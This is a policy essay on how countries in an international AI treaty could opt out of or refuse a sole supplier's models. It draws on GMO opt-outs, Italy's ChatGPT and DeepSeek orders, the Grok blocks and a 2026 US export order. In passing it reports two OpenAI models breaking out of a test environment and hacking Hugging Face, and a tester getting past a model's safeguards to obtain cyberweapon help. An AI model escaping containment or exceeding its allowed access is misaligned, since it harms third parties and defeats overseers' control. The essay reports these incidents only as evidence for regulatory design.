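The argument against opt-outs is that each refusal gives countries less reason to remain members. The developer loses income and has to support more versions of its models. Voters who see a neighbouring country reject an unpopular model will ask their own government to do the same. A member that uses almost none of the developer's products may see little reason to keep forbidding its own companies to build better ones.

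Airlines raised a similar fear after the 737 MAX groundings. Bloomberg's *Airlines Warn Max Clashes Have Fractured Plane-Approvals Process* (2019) reported that in December 2019 their trade body, the International Air Transport Association, warned that the split between regulators could undermine mutual recognition, and that such splits could add years to the certification of new models. The warning had some basis, since the head of EASA had promised that the agency would keep its ban, whatever the FAA did, unless it got satisfactory answers, according to FlightGlobal's *Response to Max crashes will define Boeing*.

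But this was a forecast from an industry that loses money when there are delays, and Article 33 is still in force. The groundings also followed two crashes that the FAA, as the certifying authority, had failed to prevent. The groundings show a loss of trust in the FAA at least as much as any danger in letting countries refuse.

The crop opt-out is a fairer test of whether a joint approval system can survive refusals, because many countries used it freely. The system survived 19 refusals, but the test was an easy one because the countries that grew modified maize stayed in. It does not show what would have happened if the largest buyers had left, and a loss of that kind would threaten an AI developer that relied on deployment fees.

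Supporters of opt-outs reply that without them, fewer states would join, or those that joined would break the rules. The crop dispute is good evidence for the claim about rule-breaking. Countries kept bans that the food safety authority had rejected, and the Commission tolerated them, so the strict rule did not produce the uniformity it was meant to. AFP's *15 EU nations opt to stay GMO-free* (2015) describes the opt-out as a compromise that EU leaders reached after neither side had prevailed since 2010.

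EU lawmakers also hoped that the opt-out would improve the approval process, but a decade later MON 810 was still the only genetically modified crop that EU farmers grew commercially. Letting reluctant countries opt out does not guarantee that they will stop obstructing approvals for everyone else.

Those countries were already in the EU, so their behaviour is weak evidence about joining, and Denmark is a more useful example. In June 1992 its voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which could not take effect until every member of the European Community had ratified it. The other governments agreed to Danish opt-outs on the single currency, defence, justice and citizenship, and in May 1993 Danish voters accepted the treaty.

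Intelsat made different concessions to bring countries in. The United States promised its partners a renegotiation, and the resulting agreement capped the US share of the vote at 40% and made regional satellite systems easier to set up. Forethought attributes Intelsat's later privatisation partly to competition, including from regional systems. This partly supports the fear of unravelling, but the competition came from permission to build separate systems rather than from members' control over their own earth stations.

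An AI treaty could make the same distinction. It could let members refuse to deploy a model while still binding them to the ban on training their own, and it could fix their contributions so that refusing a product did not reduce what they paid. These terms would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a government would still find it harder to defend a ban on domestic AI development if its citizens saw few benefits from the joint project.

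Returning should also be easier than leaving. Under the crop directive, a country can end its exclusion by asking, without the company's agreement. Danish voters gave up their defence opt-out in June 2022, a little over three months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

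## Whether a refusal would work against a sole supplier

A health ministry with clear legal power to refuse a model may still find that power hard to use. Doctors might get around the refusal, or the refusal might work and leave patients without a tool that nobody else sells. When governments restricted AI chatbots from private companies, most of the companies made changes within weeks. But those companies had competitors, and a sole supplier would not.

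### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order against ChatGPT under the GDPR on 30 March 2023 (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* gives two of its reasons: OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data, and it lacked a proper legal basis for training its models on that data. The order stopped OpenAI from processing personal data but did not ban the chatbot itself (Clifford Chance, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing*). A chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, though, so OpenAI cut off its Italian users.

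Two weeks later the authority published its terms for lifting the order. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to explain its use of data before people signed up, ask Italian users to confirm that they were adults, and let people object to the use of their data. It also had to correct false statements about people, or delete them if it could not correct them. OpenAI restored access on 28 April (Bloomberg Law, 2023, *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands*). It extended some of the changes to the rest of Europe.

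The Garante had less success with punishment. In November 2024, 19 months after its order, it fined OpenAI €15 million, accusing it of failures that included not reporting a data breach and not running a public information campaign that the authority had ordered (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court annulled the fine in March 2026, mainly on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Losing access to Italian users, by contrast, had led OpenAI to change the product in four weeks.

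Some Italians probably got around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release a new version of their software. The effect then disappeared. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of the anonymity software Tor and searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

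Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that users adapted quickly. That seems right, but their other measures of programmers' activity showed no significant drop, and the figures on tools for evading blocks cannot show how many people used them to reach ChatGPT. Programmers are also unusually good at evading blocks. A hospital would find it harder to use a forbidden model every day without an inspector noticing.

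Italy's action against the Chinese company DeepSeek was less effective at first. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two firms behind the chatbot how they handled personal data. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to them and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected the argument about the GDPR and ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, immediately and indefinitely. The Garante found the same day that people in Italy could still reach the website and existing users could still log in.

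datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* explains that the order did not affect copies of the model, which DeepSeek had published for anyone to use and modify. An Italian company could run the model on its own computers without sending data to China.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, later got more from DeepSeek. It accused the company of failing to warn users that its chatbot could hallucinate, or present false information as fact. After months of negotiation, DeepSeek agreed to work on the problem and to launch a version for Italy, its first for any single country (The Star, 2026, *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*). The company had 120 days to report on its compliance, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and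 Nova AI*. The authority accepted that current technology cannot eliminate hallucinations. DeepSeek had denied being in the Italian market a year earlier, so it had presumably decided since then that it wanted Italian customers.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). People were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Indonesia announced its restriction on 10 January (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*), and Malaysia followed a day later.

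Both governments could use existing rules on online content instead of a law on AI. Indonesia's communications ministry can block online services under a 2020 regulation that makes the services responsible for prohibited content, and Malaysia's communications regulator has powers over online content under a 1998 act. The Malaysian regulator also hired lawyers to begin legal proceedings, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

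Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks and Indonesia after about three. Musk's social network X, which carries Grok, had promised Malaysia extra safeguards and given Indonesia a written commitment to prevent misuse. The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* reports that Indonesia's ministry said it would keep checking and could suspend Grok again. xAI also told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market by excluding all pornography.

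Apparently nobody has measured how many people evaded these blocks. Even a perfect block would not have stopped someone abroad from using Grok to make a fake image of a Malaysian woman. The health ministry would not have that problem, because a model misreads a hospital's notes only if somebody at the hospital uses it.

In these cases the companies mostly agreed to notices, warnings, filters and age checks, which cost little. Testing the model on local patients' notes, as the ministry requests, would also be cheap. Retraining the model if it failed the test would be a much bigger demand, and none of these cases shows a company retraining a large model for one country.

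### When the developer's home state decides

A country can also lose access to a model that its own regulator accepts. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort users by nationality.

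The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export control regulations, which let officials impose a licence requirement by letter, but he doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The administration said a tester had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help with a cyberweapon, but Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

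Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use (Steptoe, *The Weekly Inference*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

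American officials thus set the terms on which people in every other country could use these models. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that countries outside the United States must now choose between models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, largely from China. In October it was still unclear whether the administration's unpublished rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

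An international developer might not solve this problem. No single government would own it, but its computers and staff would still be in particular countries. MacAskill's draft would put half of the developer's computing power in the United States. Even if the developer had immunity, the companies it hired to build its models might not, and would then have to obey an American export order. The draft's shutdown switches might also let any of the nine founding governments do what one government did in June.

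A treaty could forbid host countries from applying export controls to a model that the developer had released. It could let a host shut the model down in an emergency for, say, 72 hours, after which only the council or the clearing body could extend the shutdown. But a host could still break these rules, because it would control the data centres on its territory. A country that wanted reliable access would want data centres in several countries, each able to serve its hospitals if the others were shut down.

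### How a monopoly changes the bargain

When Italy restricted ChatGPT, OpenAI risked permanently losing Italian customers to a competitor. A sole supplier would lose only the income from the months of delay, because its customers could not get an equally capable model elsewhere. It could therefore wait longer before making changes.

The ministry would find it harder to hold out against a sole supplier than in a competitive market. A country that refuses a model loses whatever advantage that model has over the best alternative its hospitals can use. In a competitive market, another company's product may be nearly as good. Under the treaty, the alternative would be an older model or one trained below the threshold. The gap in quality could be small at first and widen every year. It would matter much less for tasks that a modest model already does well, such as drafting appointment letters,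 than for difficult diagnoses.

However, the developer would depend on its member countries in ways that OpenAI does not depend on Italy. They would pay for its training runs, vote on its leadership and budget, and provide the land and electricity for its data centres. Some could apply stronger pressure. Forethought lists threats other countries could use to bring the United States into a joint project, such as withholding advanced chips or the machines that make them, barring their citizens from American AI projects, and closing their markets to American AI. The Netherlands and South Korea could still make some of these threats after joining, although carrying them out might breach the treaty.

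A country of 10 million people with no chip industry has little leverage beyond withholding the fees its hospitals pay, so it would do better to act with other countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve a real choice. Health ministries could apply this idea by agreeing on one test and jointly refusing the model until it passes. This would work best for countries that share a language, because one trial could serve all of them and the developer could satisfy them all with one correction.

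The developer could also put pressure on the ministry by raising its prices, delaying the country's access to the next model, or threatening to cut off the tax office unless the hospitals accepted the model too. A treaty that lets members opt out of particular uses should therefore forbid the developer to penalise them for doing so. Fixed prices and separate contracts for hospitals and tax offices would also help.

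### When delay costs more than the harm it avoids

Suppose a model would prevent 20 deaths a month in a country's hospitals if it read local notes well, but would cause 30 extra deaths a month if it had a hidden fault. The ministry puts the chance of a fault at 20%. A local test would take three months and would certainly find any fault. Without the test, hospitals would start using the model at once and would take three months to notice any fault.

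The cost of waiting depends on what hospitals can use during the test. The right-hand column assumes that they have a rival model, already tested, that prevents 15 deaths a month:

| Illustration: expected deaths | No rival model | Tested rival available |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that waiting causes | 48 | 12 |
| Deaths that waiting prevents | 18 | 27 |
| Net effect of waiting | 30 more deaths | 15 fewer deaths |

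With no rival supplier, waiting three months has an 80% chance of leading to 20 more deaths a month, an expected loss of 48 lives, and a 20% chance of preventing 30 deaths a month, an expected saving of 18. If hospitals can use a rival's model that saves 15 lives a month, waiting leads to only five more deaths a month if the new model works. If the new model is faulty, waiting saves 45 lives a month, because hospitals avoid the 30 deaths it would cause and still save 15 lives with the rival's model.

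The three-month wait saves lives if the chance of a fault is above 10% with the rival, but only if it is above 40% without one. Between those figures, the monopoly makes a wait that would otherwise save lives harmful, even though the model and the test are the same.

The result also depends heavily on timing. If the developer gave testers quick access and the test took one month, waiting would save 18 lives and lose 16, even without a rival. If hospitals would need a year to notice the fault, a three-month test would save 72 lives and lose 48. The ministry might also give more weight to deaths that a model causes than to deaths it fails to prevent, and many patients would agree. But the ministry would have a weak case for a slow test of a model that was probably safe and had no substitute.

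### Countries outside the treaty

A non-member's regulators might have more legal freedom than a member's, because the developer's immunity and the members' promises would not automatically bind them. But they would have less bargaining power. Under the "Intelsat for AGI" draft, even non-members in good standing could buy access only to models that the organisation had chosen to open up.

Refusing a model would not break the draft's rules on good standing, so under those rules a non-member could keep one model out of its hospitals and still buy others. But the organisation decides who is in good standing by a two-thirds vote, which cannot pass without US support, and the draft provides no appeal. A country in a dispute with the United States over something unrelated to AI would have reason to worry that its hospitals could lose access to the models.

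Forethought intends the threat of exclusion to discourage other countries from racing to build dangerous systems. That aim is reasonable, but the draft would cut a country that broke the rules out of all trade related to AI, and a hospital there that relied on the model would suffer. An exception for existing medical uses would make the penalty less cruel but slightly weaker. Until a treaty included such an exception, a careful non-member would keep an older system ready, just as European banks must plan for the loss of a critical supplier.

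### Paid access and published weights

Whether a refusal worked would depend almost as much on how the developer releases the model as on the law. The developer can block paid access from one country, although some people will get around the block. But it cannot take back weights it has published. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that action after a release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models.

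A copy that the developer licenses to a hospital falls between the two:

| | Paid access | Copy licensed to a hospital | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model out of a country | Mostly possible, through the developer or internet companies | Possible, by forbidding installation | Hardly possible |
| Withdrawing a faulty version | Quick, if the developer cooperates | By order to the hospital | Only from users whom regulators can find |
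| Risk that the developer or its host cuts off users | High | Low, unless the copy has a remote switch | Almost none |
| Licensing local users | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Paid access gives a country the best chance of keeping a model out, but also makes it easiest for others to cut off the country's access. Governments will prefer paid access if they mainly fear misuse, and weights they can keep if they mainly fear dependence. A licensed copy on local computers seems the best compromise for hospitals, because the regulator knows who has the model and an order like the one in June would not stop the copy from running.

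Regulators can license local users however the model is supplied. A medical council can discipline a doctor who uses an unapproved model to choose a dose, whether the doctor reached it through a website or downloaded it. An inspector can look for it on a hospital's computers. Licensing works well for professionals because they can lose their licence, but it works badly for patients at home who ask the model about chest pain. A ministry should not claim that a block on hospitals protects these patients.

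### Expertise and information

A regulator must be able to judge a model to decide sensibly whether to refuse it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Most countries could not afford even that many specialists, and many still have weak regulators for ordinary medicines.

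National bodies can still do useful tests on leading models. The US Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested Fable's new safety filter, according to Steptoe. But the department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw the model, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to cooperate. A smaller country might not get the same access from a sole supplier.

The health ministry can test a model on local notes without a laboratory of that kind. Thirty doctors, using a few hundred notes from their own hospital, could do much of the work with someone who can design a fair trial and recognise when the developer has changed the model.

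Even good staff cannot respond to an incident they have not heard about. Stan reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the break-in, and Hugging Face, as a technology company, could investigate it for itself. But if a model sent heart attack patients home, their families might never learn that it was to blame. Fewer outsiders would be able to spot such faults in an exclusive developer's models, and the developer's members might prefer to discuss an embarrassing fault in private.

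National regulators would therefore need rights that they could use without the permission of the developer's council:

- Access to a model at least 30 days before release, so that they can test it on local data that the developer does not see.
- A report within 72 hours of any serious incident in their country, and of any fault elsewhere that could affect their users.
- A list of the hospitals, banks and public bodies in their country that use the model, with the version each one has.
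- Records of what the model did before a serious error, with patients' names removed where possible.
- Permission to share test results with other regulators, except for details that would help someone build a weapon.

The 72-hour limit is similar to the GDPR's rule for reporting data breaches, but would also cover faults that expose no personal data. Early reports will often be incomplete or wrong, so the developer should be able to correct them without penalty. If the developer missed the deadline, the treaty could let the country suspend the affected use until the report arrived. A country without testers could ask a neighbour's regulator to use the access rights on its behalf.
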